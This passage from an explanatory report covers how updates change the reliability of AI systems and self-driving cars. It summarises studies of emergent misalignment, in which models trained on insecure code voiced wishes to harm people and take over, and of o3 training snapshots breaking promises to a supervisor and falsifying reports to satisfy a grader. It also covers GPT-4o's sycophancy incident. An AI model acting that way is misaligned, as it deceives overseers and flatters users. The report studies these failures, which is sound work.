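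Some regressions affect qualities that users never thought to ask for. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) examined updates to GPT-4o and Llama 3 and found that the new versions usually met a given requirement about as well as before or better, but did worse in 22.9 percent of cases. Drops of more than 20 percent were almost twice as common when the instructions didn't state the requirement. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48 percent less likely than the May version to write answers that readers could skim, a change that tests based on the written instructions would miss.

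### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

An early dispute about model updates was over what should count as a failure. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6 to 2.4 percent, and the share of its programs that ran without editing from 52 to 10 percent. Many readers took this as proof that OpenAI had made the model worse.

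The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that the model's behaviour had changed but that the study had not shown a loss of ability. Every number in the test was prime. The March version called almost every number prime and the June version called almost every number composite, so the test had measured which answer each version favoured. The June version's programs had failed to run because the researchers left in the formatting marks it put around the code.

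The critics were right about ability, but a change in behaviour can still cause failures. Software that ran GPT-4's programs directly would have failed because of the formatting marks, even though removing them takes one line of code. In Yu and colleagues' 2026 study, the update to GPT-5 Mini that did so badly with one set of grading instructions slightly improved accuracy with another, which had the model check each passage against a list of questions. An AI model's failure rate therefore depends on its instructions and the surrounding software as well as on users' questions.

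### Narrow training with broad effects

Further training can also change behaviour that has no obvious connection to the training examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write programs with security holes. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model's answers to unrelated questions then expressed a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world. Neither appeared in the training examples. Betley and colleagues named the effect *emergent misalignment*. It appeared in about 20 percent of answers to eight questions that they selected after finding the answers interesting, and in 6 percent of answers to 48 questions chosen in advance.

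*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, so the code alone cannot explain it. One explanation is that the model infers from bad examples what kind of author to imitate, and then imitates that author everywhere.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports this with an experiment on a model's internal activity. The researchers found that four unrelated kinds of training shared a pattern of activity that was present before any extra training. Blocking this pattern during training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding it to a model with no extra training produced misalignment of up to 45.4 percent. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*,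 likewise found that narrow training shifted internal activity in similar ways on the training prompts and on unrelated test questions. If many behaviours depend on the same internal pattern, a developer cannot adjust one through that pattern without affecting the others.

Researchers still disagree about why the effect spreads so far. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the explanations are hard to compare because each rests on a different combination of models, data and training methods. The side effects also vary with the training examples. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice tend to give harmful recommendations.

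Narrow training does not always have this effect. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open models, comparing each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became significantly more misaligned in both of their training runs. The models also learned most of the task before the misalignment appeared. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90 percent of the new skill. But to know when to stop, a developer has to keep testing behaviour that the training was not meant to change.

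### A failure that grew with training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model trained this way may learn to do whatever the grader rewards, even when its developers want something else. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in four snapshots from an OpenAI o3 training run without safety training.

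The researchers trained two copies of a snapshot of the model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. They did this instead of asking the model directly because it might recognise a test and give the answer it expected the testers to want. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then got a programming task that it could complete only with a certain tool, and had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

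The late snapshot broke its promise 87 percent of the time when its documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The grader's described preference also affected the late snapshot more in a second test, where it had an incentive to falsify a report.

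The researchers repeated the comparison with harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader again rose during training, but on two of the four main sets the increase was smaller and the evidence was mixed. They considered other explanations, such as later snapshots absorbing the documents better, and found that none accounted for the results. The snapshots lacked safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

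This result conflicts with a basic assumption of the growth models, that testing reveals faults and removing them can only help. In reinforcement learning, the grader's verdicts also shape the model. If training teaches a model to seek the grader's approval, failures the grader can detect become rarer, while those it cannot detect may become more common. Højmark and colleagues add that training on a wider range of tasks may not fix this. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, a model that seeks approval acts exactly like one that does what its developers intend.

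### Two incidents in 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that together these changes had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

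OpenAI's usual tests of the update and a trial with a small number of users had given good results. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for flattery and released the update. It could not then fix the problem by finding and correcting a faulty line of code. It first rewrote the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, then restored the previous version, which also removed any improvements the update had made.

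Ordinary bugs still occur in the software around a model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced several weeks of poor answers from its Claude models to three faults in the systems that run them. One fault, which began on 5 August 2025, initially sent 0.8 percent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests then raised the share to 16 percent in the worst hour of 31 August. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

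These failures fit well with a growth model's assumption that faults are separate and removable. Engineers could identify and repair each fault without retraining Claude. But this took them weeks, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so Anthropic's tests missed the decline. As with CrowdStrike's detection rules, a record of changes to the main component, here the model's weights, would have contained no new entries.

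### Why failure rates often fall anyway

Successive models from the same developer usually share much of their training data, methods and tests. A developer can also turn a past failure into a permanent test. Retraining can bring the failure back, but the test still works on the next model. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add checks for flattery to its release process.

The measurements above also show plenty of progress. Sheng and Lu tested five updates on six sets of questions, and overall accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 comparisons. Even on the academic questions, Qwen3 got wrong only about half as many of the questions Qwen2.5 had answered correctly as an unrelated model of the same accuracy would have. With the first set of grading instructions that Yu and colleagues used, replacing Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 changed 6.7 percent of all grades from right to wrong and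 21.8 percent from wrong to right. Google released Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash between May and September 2026, and regressions became rarer with each of these small updates.

Part of this progress may reflect which abilities developers choose to measure. Companies decide which models to release partly by their scores on widely used tests of mathematics and programming, so those scores should improve more reliably than behaviour that nobody tests. For example, an update that did well on OpenAI's standard tests made GPT-4o flatter users more.

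The Littlewood-Verrall model suits a series of AI versions better than the other classical models do, because it doesn't count faults and allows a new version to be worse than the last. But it tracks only one failure rate, so a developer using it would need a separate record for each kind of failure, because an AI model can get better at arithmetic and also become more likely to break a promise.

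## What happened when growth models were applied to self-driving cars?

Few companies publish how often their AI systems fail, and fewer still publish how much people use them. Self-driving car companies in California have to do both. Since 2014 the state has let them test cars on public roads with a human in the driver's seat. A *disengagement* occurs when the human takes over because the car warns that it can't continue safely or because the human thinks the car is driving unsafely. Each company must report its disengagements to the state every year, along with the miles its cars drove themselves each month.

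During the tests, the companies kept revising the software, including the neural networks that learn from driving data. Their reports were probably the first long public failure record of a learning system under constant revision. Disengagements are also common enough to analyse. *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) counted 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents in reports from 2014 to 2017, or about 127 disengagements for every accident.

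### Forecasting the next disengagement

By the 3/n rule, a company would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its cars kill people no more often than human drivers do. Merkel (2018), in *Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events*, doubted that any company could keep its software unchanged for that long, and proposed growth models to make use of the record of earlier versions. Only two companies had driven enough in California to test the models. Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, had driven about 1.4 million miles, and Cruise, owned by General Motors, had driven 141,000.

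Merkel measured exposure in miles and tried two models, the Musa–Okumoto logarithmic model and the S-shaped Gompertz model. The logarithmic model fitted both companies' full records better.

Merkel tested the forecasts by fitting the models to the first two-thirds of the months and comparing the curves with the remaining data. The fitting program couldn't find a plausible Gompertz curve for either company. The logarithmic model predicted too few disengagements for Waymo and too many for Cruise, but its standard error was only slightly larger than when it was fitted to the whole record, rising from 2.5 to 2.9 for Waymo and from 2.5 to 2.8 for Cruise.

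This test was easier than it looks because Merkel compared cumulative totals. Each month's total includes all the earlier months, so even a crude forecast stays near the true curve for a while. The California mileage also left out much of the debugging, since Waymo ran simulations, used a private test track and was moving much of its road testing to Arizona, which didn't require companies to report disengagements. Merkel considered the forecasts surprisingly good given these gaps.

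In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted eight growth models to 51 months of Waymo's data and forecast the distance to the next disengagement after each of the 528 recorded. They scored the forecasts with the stricter methods that Littlewood and others had developed for ordinary programs. Waymo had reported only monthly totals, so the researchers placed each month's disengagements at random points within that month's mileage, and repeated this to see how much the placement affected the results.

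Most of the models were biased. The Goel–Okumoto model was too optimistic, while Littlewood's model and the Littlewood–Verrall model were too pessimistic. The logarithmic model had the best u-plot, meaning its predicted probabilities came closest to how often disengagements occurred. Recalibration removed most of the bias from the other models and brought their forecasts closer together, though it made the logarithmic model slightly more pessimistic. After about the 400th disengagement, four of the five recalibrated models compared were equally accurate, and Goel–Okumoto was less accurate.

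At the end of the 51-month record, the better models predicted a median distance of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. If the disengagement rate is constant, that corresponds to an average of about 10,000 to 11,500 miles. Waymo's cars averaged about 12,100 miles per disengagement over the two years to November 2019, which partly overlap the record. The forecast would therefore have been a reasonable guide for planning test drives.

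### Was every company improving?

From December 2017, companies had to report the exact date of each disengagement. In *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, Hong, Min and colleagues (2021) used the next two years of reports to model each car separately at four companies. They assumed that a car's expected number of disengagements on a given day equals its mileage that day times a rate, which changes over time and is the same for all of a company's cars. They fitted three standard growth curves for this rate and a more flexible curve for comparison.

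According to the best standard curve for each company, Waymo's disengagement rate fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 per 1,000 miles, and Cruise's from 0.2 to 0.05. Pony AI's fell from 10 to 0.1, but its starting figure is uncertain because two cars that had driven very little accounted for all its disengagements in the first 200 days. Zoox's rate stayed at about 0.6. The researchers found no sign that some of a company's cars were more prone to disengagements than others.

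The Gompertz model, which had failed Merkel's forecasting test, was the best standard model for Waymo and Cruise, although its lead over the logarithmic model was negligible for Waymo. The study measured only how well the curves fitted past data, not how well they forecast.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, later analyzed the same record and found weaker evidence that Waymo had improved. They fitted a constant monthly percentage change to each company's monthly totals. Waymo's totals varied about twice as much as expected under a Poisson process, so they widened the margin of error. With the wider margin, chance alone could explain Waymo's apparent decline.

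| Company | Miles driven | Disengagements | Disengagements per 1,000 miles | Estimated change in rate per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2,710,000 | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1%, possibly zero |
| Cruise | 1,279,000 | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 191,000 | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% |
| Zoox | 98,000 | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8%, possibly zero |

A fall of 2.1 percent a month would cut the rate by about 40 percent in two years, so Waymo's data are consistent with both a large improvement and none at all. Monthly totals hide differences between cars and routes, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that changes in either could have caused the extra variation. The table also isn't a ranking of the companies by skill, since Cruise and Zoox were testing in San Francisco's city traffic.

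### Why a falling rate cannot approve the latest version

The researchers who forecast Waymo's disengagements warned against using such forecasts to decide whether a car is safe. In 2019 they described growth models as a practical aid for planning road tests. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) raised two objections to using the models for anything more.

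Disengagements don't measure safety. A driver may take over because the ride is uncomfortable, or because they don't trust the car in unfamiliar traffic. At other times neither the car nor the driver notices a danger, and only luck prevents a crash. As the software improves, drivers may also pay less attention or trust the car too much. Suppose dangerous situations fall from ten to eight per 10,000 miles, while the share that drivers catch falls from 90 to 60 percent. Disengagements would drop from 9 to 4.8 per 10,000 miles, but the dangerous situations that nobody catches would rise from 1 to 3.2.

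In the early California record, accidents and disengagements followed different trends. Merkel discusses a study by Favarò and colleagues, which found that Waymo's accidents through 2017 had risen in proportion to its mileage, so the accident rate had not improved. Merkel's explanation is that safety drivers had prevented many of the accidents that the earlier software would have caused, and that other road users had caused some of the rest. If so, neither count directly measures how safe the car would be without a driver. A company could also improve its figures by telling drivers to take over less often, an incentive that both Merkel and Zhao's group warned about.

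The other objection would apply even if danger could be measured perfectly. A falling trend in failures can't show that the latest update is an improvement, as Littlewood had warned about the last fix to an ordinary program. A growth model's forecast won't change until the new version fails.

This delay matters more when failures are rare. Waymo's cars had 224 disengagements in two years, or one every 3.3 days. If an update had made them ten times as frequent, there would have been about three a day, and engineers could have spotted the problem within days. Deaths are far rarer, with American drivers causing roughly one for every 92 million miles. If Waymo's cars had been as safe as those drivers and an update had made them ten times as deadly, the same fleet would have driven for nearly seven years, on average, before the first death.

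Zhao and colleagues say that a trend could support a safety decision if engineers had sound evidence that every update makes the car more reliable. They add that nobody has yet found a way to show this and that it may be impossible. Restricting how the software learns or testing it in simulators before each release might help.

They do see one legitimate role for growth models in a safety assessment. A well-calibrated forecast could supply a *prior*, meaning what an assessor believes about the new version's failure rate before seeing its record. The assessor would first have to remove unnecessary takeovers from the disengagement record and add the dangers that drivers missed. Predictions made with 99 percent confidence would also have to be correct 99 percent of the time, and researchers have rarely checked calibration at that level. Even Waymo's 528 disengagements provide only a weak check,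 since a perfectly calibrated model would be expected to get only about five such predictions wrong.

### How a better driver can make a more dangerous car

Some self-driving cars have a separate *safety monitor*, a simpler system that brakes when the driving software is about to cause a crash. Engineers can test the monitor thoroughly and leave it unchanged while they retrain the driving software. They can measure the share of crashes it prevents once and reuse the figure only if retraining doesn't change that share. For example, if the retrained software alone would crash once in 1,000 kilometres and the monitor still prevents 90 percent of crashes, the car should crash once in 10,000 kilometres.

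Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested whether this share stays the same as the driving software learns. They trained a neural network to drive in CARLA, a city traffic simulator, and saved it at five stages of training. Each saved version attempted the same 2,400 trips, which covered 150 routes at four levels of traffic, with four random variations of each combination. A trip ended when the car crashed or reached its destination.

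The monitor used no machine learning and tracked obstacles with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The researchers replayed each trip and let the monitor brake only during the last two seconds before a crash, so it could prevent crashes but never cause them. These are the results with twice the usual number of other vehicles on the road.

| Training stage | Crashes per km without the monitor | Share of crashes the monitor prevented | Crashes per km with the monitor |
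|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.278 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 71% | 0.220 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 73% | 0.213 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

Between stages 2 and 5, the driving software would have crashed 26 percent less often on its own, but the car as a whole, including the monitor, crashed 18 percent more often. Training had disproportionately eliminated crashes that the monitor could have prevented, so the monitor could prevent a smaller share of those that remained.

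If an engineer had measured the monitor's performance at stage 2 and assumed it would stay the same, they would have predicted about 0.107 crashes per kilometre at stage 5, averaged over the four levels of traffic. The actual figure was 0.174, so the prediction would have been 39 percent too low.

With at most 600 trips at each level of traffic, an increase of 18 percent could partly be chance. But at all four levels, the monitor prevented a smaller share of crashes at stage 5 than at stage 2, and the whole car crashed more often. The simulated cars were far worse than any a company would put on the road, and Terrosi and colleagues don't claim that the problem is common. Their experiment shows that the whole car can crash more often after its driving software is retrained, so engineers need to test the whole car again whenever they retrain it. The human safety driver in a disengagement report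 is also a monitor, and may likewise catch a smaller share of the remaining mistakes as the software improves.

### What 271 million miles can show

Waymo's cars now carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat to take over, so crashes have become the main public measure. In September 2026 the company compared its cars with human drivers over all its driverless miles through June. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes Waymo's result of 841 fewer injury-causing crashes, a reduction of 82 percent. This implies about 185 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, reports that the comparison covers 271 million miles and finds the result promising, but cautions that it depends on the method.

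In an independent comparison, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The two studies are good evidence that Waymo's cars have, on average, crashed much less often than people do.

That average covers many versions of the software, so it is a poor measure of how safe the latest one is. Suppose the latest version has driven 5 million of the 271 million miles. At the average rate, it should have had between three and four injury crashes. If it were twice as dangerous, it would have had about seven, and Waymo's total would have risen less than 2 percent, from 185 to 188 or 189. Even seven crashes in those 5 million miles wouldn't be enough to be sure that the version was worse, because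 the average rate would produce seven or more about 6 percent of the time.

The average also combines different driving conditions. Popov (2026), in *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that assessors should estimate a separate accident rate for each kind of condition and weight the rates by how often cars meet it. For example, a car might have 0.6 injury crashes per million miles on city streets and 2 on freeways. If freeways grew from 5 to 30 percent of its mileage, its overall rate would rise from 0.67 to 1.02, even though neither the car nor the roads had changed. Popov shows that a weighted estimate can get worse without any accidents, because cars have begun to spend more time in conditions where they have had little testing.

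On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three of them had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026). In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). Its cars kept operating on ordinary streets.

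Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), so they would not have added to a count of injury crashes. The department still considered the cars an imminent hazard because construction closures contain workers and equipment. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective steps, but cars had entered closures again. A low average crash rate is therefore not enough to tell whether a particular repair has worked.

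The department will keep the restriction in place until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. Miles are a poor measure of exposure for that purpose, since a car can drive thousands of them without meeting a closed lane. The probability of failure on demand is more suitable, with each closure a car meets counting as one demand. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 representative encounters without a mistake, all with the repaired version.

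## How much does an old version's record say about a new version?

A newly released version has no operating record, while the version it replaces may have years of use. An assessor could discard the old record or add it to the new one as if nothing had changed. Suppose the old version handled 10,000 uses and the new one has handled 100, both without a failure. By the 3/n rule, the new version's own record shows only that it fails on fewer than about 3 percent of uses. Pooling the two records lowers that bound about a hundredfold, to 0.03 percent.

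### Rules for evidence after a change

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, doesn't let an old version's record count as evidence for a new version. Its "proven in use" rules accept past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions, according to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*. They consider this too strict because a small change can ruin a system's reliability but rarely does, so the old record is still relevant, though less than before. Other guidelines allow evidence from before a change. Aghazadeh Chakherlou (2024), in *A Contribution to Probabilistic Dependability Assessment*, objects that these guidelines don't specify how much weight to give that evidence, which encourages overconfidence.

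Some rules instead compare the new system with the old one. French law requires a changed railway system to be "globally at least equivalent" in safety to what existed before. The maker of a medical device can get simplified approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by showing "substantial equivalence" to a device already on the market. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues describe both rules in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (2020), and remark that nobody seemed to have worked out what such claims of equivalence imply mathematically.

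The FDA also lets makers of AI devices get some changes approved in advance. It finalized its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. A plan should describe the modifications the manufacturer intends to make and its methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and should assess their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Updates covered by an approved plan don't need a new marketing application, though other changes may (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has since finalized a document on how other agencies could adopt such plans (RAPS, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*). In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to evaluate devices that use generative AI before they go on sale and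 monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026).

A change control plan sets out in advance how a manufacturer will test an update, but it leaves open how much the old version's record should count towards confidence in the new one.

### Reasoning from the worst case

An assessor can use Bayesian statistics to give the old record partial weight. They start with a prior, which is what they believe about the failure rate before seeing the operating record, and use the record to update it to a *posterior*, which is what they should believe afterward. When a system has never failed, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and assessors often choose a curve for it because that curve makes the mathematics easy. A full curve assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, which is far more than anyone can defend.

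In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor specifies only the few beliefs they can justify. The method then computes the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give.

Zhao and colleagues applied this to the claim that a self-driving car kills people no more often than human drivers do, which in the United States means at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Under the classical 3/n rule, supporting that claim with 95 percent confidence takes 275 million miles without a death. Suppose that, before any road testing, the assessor is 90 percent confident that the car meets a target 100 times stricter, perhaps because engineers have thoroughly verified its simple backup safety system.

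The worst prior consistent with that belief has two points. It puts 90 percent of the probability exactly at the strict target, because the belief doesn't justify assuming a lower rate. It puts the other 10 percent just above the human rate, where the claim is false but takes the most driving to disprove. A far more dangerous car would soon kill someone, so many miles without a death would rule it out.

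The odds that the claim is true therefore start at 9 to 1. Let p be the human rate and ε (epsilon) the strict target. After n miles without a death, the odds have grown to

9 × e<sup>(p − ε)n</sup>.

A confidence of 95 percent means odds of 19 to 1, so the exponential has to reach 19/9, or about 2.1. That takes 69 million miles, a quarter of the classical figure.

The saving comes entirely from the prior belief. If the assessor began with only 10 percent confidence that the car meets the strict target, the car would need 476 million miles, well above the classical figure. With 50 percent, it would need about 273 million, almost the same as the classical figure. However, "95 percent confidence" means different things in the two methods. In the Bayesian method, it is the probability that the car meets the bound, given the assessor's beliefs and the record, whereas in the classical method it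 describes only how unlikely a worse car was to pass the test.

The method requires much more evidence once failures have occurred. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many miles a car that has killed 43 people must have driven to support a claim that it is 20 percent safer than human drivers. The classical answer is about 5 billion miles, while the conservative one is 79 billion, even if the assessor starts out 90 percent confident that the car's death rate is at or below the strict target. That belief leaves open a rate of almost zero, which would make 43 deaths nearly impossible, so each death counts heavily against the part of the prior at or below the target.

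The most cautious prior depends on the question being asked. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give a general solution for the chance that software will get through its next m uses without failing. The most cautious prior for that question differs from the one for a bound on the failure rate, so an assessor who borrows a "conservative" prior from one question to answer another may be too optimistic.

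### Why a certain improvement can still mislead

Suppose an assessor has a complete, well-supported prior for the old version's failure rate and is certain that the new version is no worse. Littlewood and colleagues proved that using the old version's prior for the new one is optimistic once testing begins, even though it looks cautious.

For example, suppose the old version fails either once in 100 uses or once in 100,000, with equal probability, and the new version then completes 1,000 uses without failing. If the new version has the same two possible rates, the test almost rules out the worse one, because a program that fails once in 100 uses has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of completing 1,000 without failing. The expected chance of failure on the next use is then about 1 in 96,000.

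But perhaps the update helped only if the old version was bad, cutting its failures from one in 100 uses to one in 1,000. The new version is still certainly no worse than the old one, but a program that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 37 percent chance of passing this test, so the assessor can't rule it out. The expected chance of failure on the next use is now about 1 in 3,600, or 27 times higher. The forecast is worse for the improved program because testing exposes a terrible program much faster than a mediocre one.

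In one of Littlewood and colleagues' numerical examples, the old version fails on average about once in 1,000 uses, and the assessor is certain the new version is no worse. The last column shows what the assessor would conclude if they used the old version's prior for the new version.

| Failure-free uses of the new version | Worst-case chance of failure on the next use | Chance using the old version's prior |
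|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,100 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 7,200 | 1 in 12,100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 38,000 | 1 in 112,000 |

The error grows with testing, and by 100,000 uses the shortcut understates the worst case threefold.

Vaguer beliefs about the old version cause a different problem. Suppose the assessor is 99 percent confident that the old version fails no more than once in 1,000 uses and 90 percent confident that the new one is no worse, but knows nothing else. Before any testing, the worst case is that the new version fails on 11 percent of uses. Ten successful uses cut this to 0.5 percent, and 1,000 cut it to just over 0.1 percent. No amount of testing can bring it below 0.1 percent, because the old version may fail once in 1,000 uses and the new one may be exactly as good. An assessor who needs a stronger conclusion must have grounds for thinking that the old version may have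 been much better than that.

### What 69 million old miles are worth

Zhao and colleagues also asked what happens when a company updates the car. The old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for 95 percent confidence. The assessor has some level of confidence in the *no-worse claim*, that the new version's death rate is no higher than the old version's. This confidence is usually written φ, though in the Jelinski–Moranda model φ is the failure rate of a single fault.

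If φ is 100 percent, old miles count in full, and the new version needs no miles of its own. If φ is 99 percent, it needs about 19 million miles without a death. If φ is 80 percent, Zhao and colleagues' graph shows about 170 million, and their formula gives 177 million.

The case of 80 percent is easiest to follow by splitting the assessor's beliefs into the worst combination they allow. The assessor is 90 percent confident that the old version meets the strict target and 80 percent confident that the new one is no worse. These beliefs must overlap by at least 70 percent, so the worst prior has three parts:

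- a 70 percent chance that both versions exactly meet the strict target
- a 10 percent chance that both are just worse than human drivers
- a 20 percent chance that the old version is nearly perfect and the new one is just worse than human drivers

The old version's 69 million miles cut the weight of the possibility that both versions are bad from 10 to less than 5. The possibility that only the new version is bad keeps its weight of 20, because only miles driven by the new version can reduce it.

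The same formula gives the miles the new version would need at other confidence levels, with and without the old record. The middle column shows the miles needed if the assessor held the same beliefs about both versions but the old one had never been driven.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | New miles needed without the old record | New miles needed with it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69 million | 0 |
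| 99% | 79 million | 19 million |
| 95% | 112 million | 72 million |
| 90% | 144 million | 117 million |
| 80% | 194 million | 177 million |

At 99 percent confidence, the 69 million old miles replace 60 million new ones, but at 80 percent they replace only 17 million. A level of doubt that many engineers would consider modest therefore removes most of the old record's value.

If φ is below about 95 percent, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, even though the assessor has more evidence. Ignoring the old version and starting again works only if the assessor can justify 90 percent confidence that the new version meets the strict target without relying on the old one, for example because engineers have verified its backup safety system again. Here the assessor's only reason to think the new version meets the target is its relation to the old one, and with φ at 80 percent that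 guarantees only 70 percent confidence.

### When good news lowers confidence

More miles without a death on the old version raise the guaranteed confidence in the new one up to a point, then lower it. With φ at 99 percent and no miles on the new version, the guaranteed confidence that the new version is no worse than human drivers starts at 89 percent. It reaches 94 percent after 69 million old-version miles without a death and peaks at 98.8 percent after about 630 million. It then falls to 97 percent after 10 billion miles and 28 percent after 50 billion.

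The decline occurs because, in the worst prior, the old version is nearly perfect only when the new version is bad. A car that exactly met the strict target would be expected to cause between five and six deaths in 50 billion miles, so a car that caused none is probably much better than the target, perhaps nearly perfect. The combination of a nearly perfect old version and a bad new one began with a probability of 1 percent, but the record raises its probability, relative to that of the combination in which both versions meet the target, by a factor of more than 200.

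Similar reasoning applies to real replacements. Suppose a company rebuilds a system using better methods, and in past projects a randomly chosen system built with those methods was more reliable than a randomly chosen one built with the old methods 99 times out of 100. If the old system turns out to be extraordinarily reliable, it is probably one of the rare ones that the new methods don't match. Salako and colleagues give this as a reason to doubt any replacement, since the old system may have been an unusually good product of a weaker process.

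### Improvement whatever the old version was like

An assessor's 99 percent confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one is an average over the old version's possible failure rates. The assessor might be certain of improvement if the old version was poor and much less sure if it was excellent. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, studied the stronger claim that the new version is no worse with probability φ whatever the old version's true failure rate. They call this *unconditional improvement*.

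Under this condition, learning that the old version was excellent doesn't change φ, so it can't concentrate the assessor's doubt in one place. In the researchers' numerical example, more favorable evidence about the old version always raised confidence in the new one.

The condition also limits how much an old record can contribute. Suppose the old version has run without failure for so long that the assessor is sure it meets a strict target. The new version is no worse with probability φ, in which case it meets the target too. Otherwise it is worse, and in the worst case it fails slightly more often than the required bound allows. The guaranteed confidence that the new version meets the bound is therefore φ. If φ is 95 percent, the guaranteed confidence stays at 95 percent however much longer the old version runs without failure.

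Only the new version's own record can take it further. If the target is far stricter than the bound p, the confidence after n failure-free uses of the new version is

φ / (φ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>).

Suppose the bound is one failure in 10,000 uses and φ is 95 percent. Going from 95 to 99 percent confidence means raising the odds from 19 to 1 to 99 to 1, a factor of 5.2. Each failure-free use multiplies the odds by about 1.0001, so the new version needs about 16,500 of them. The requirement depends strongly on φ:

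| Confidence in the no-worse claim | Failure-free uses of the new version for 99% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 45,900 |
| 80% | 32,100 |
| 90% | 24,000 |
| 95% | 16,500 |
| 99% | 0 |

Without the old version's record, the classical method would require about 46,000 uses. So even a perfect and unlimited old record reduces the number of uses required by almost nothing if the assessor thinks the update is as likely to have made things worse as not.

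Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024), in *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*, found a similar pattern for a different measure, the chance that a changed system will run for a long period without an accident. They assumed that the assessor has some confidence that the design contains no faults. The old version's record helped substantially, mostly while the new version had little operating experience, but again there was a limit to how much the old record could help.

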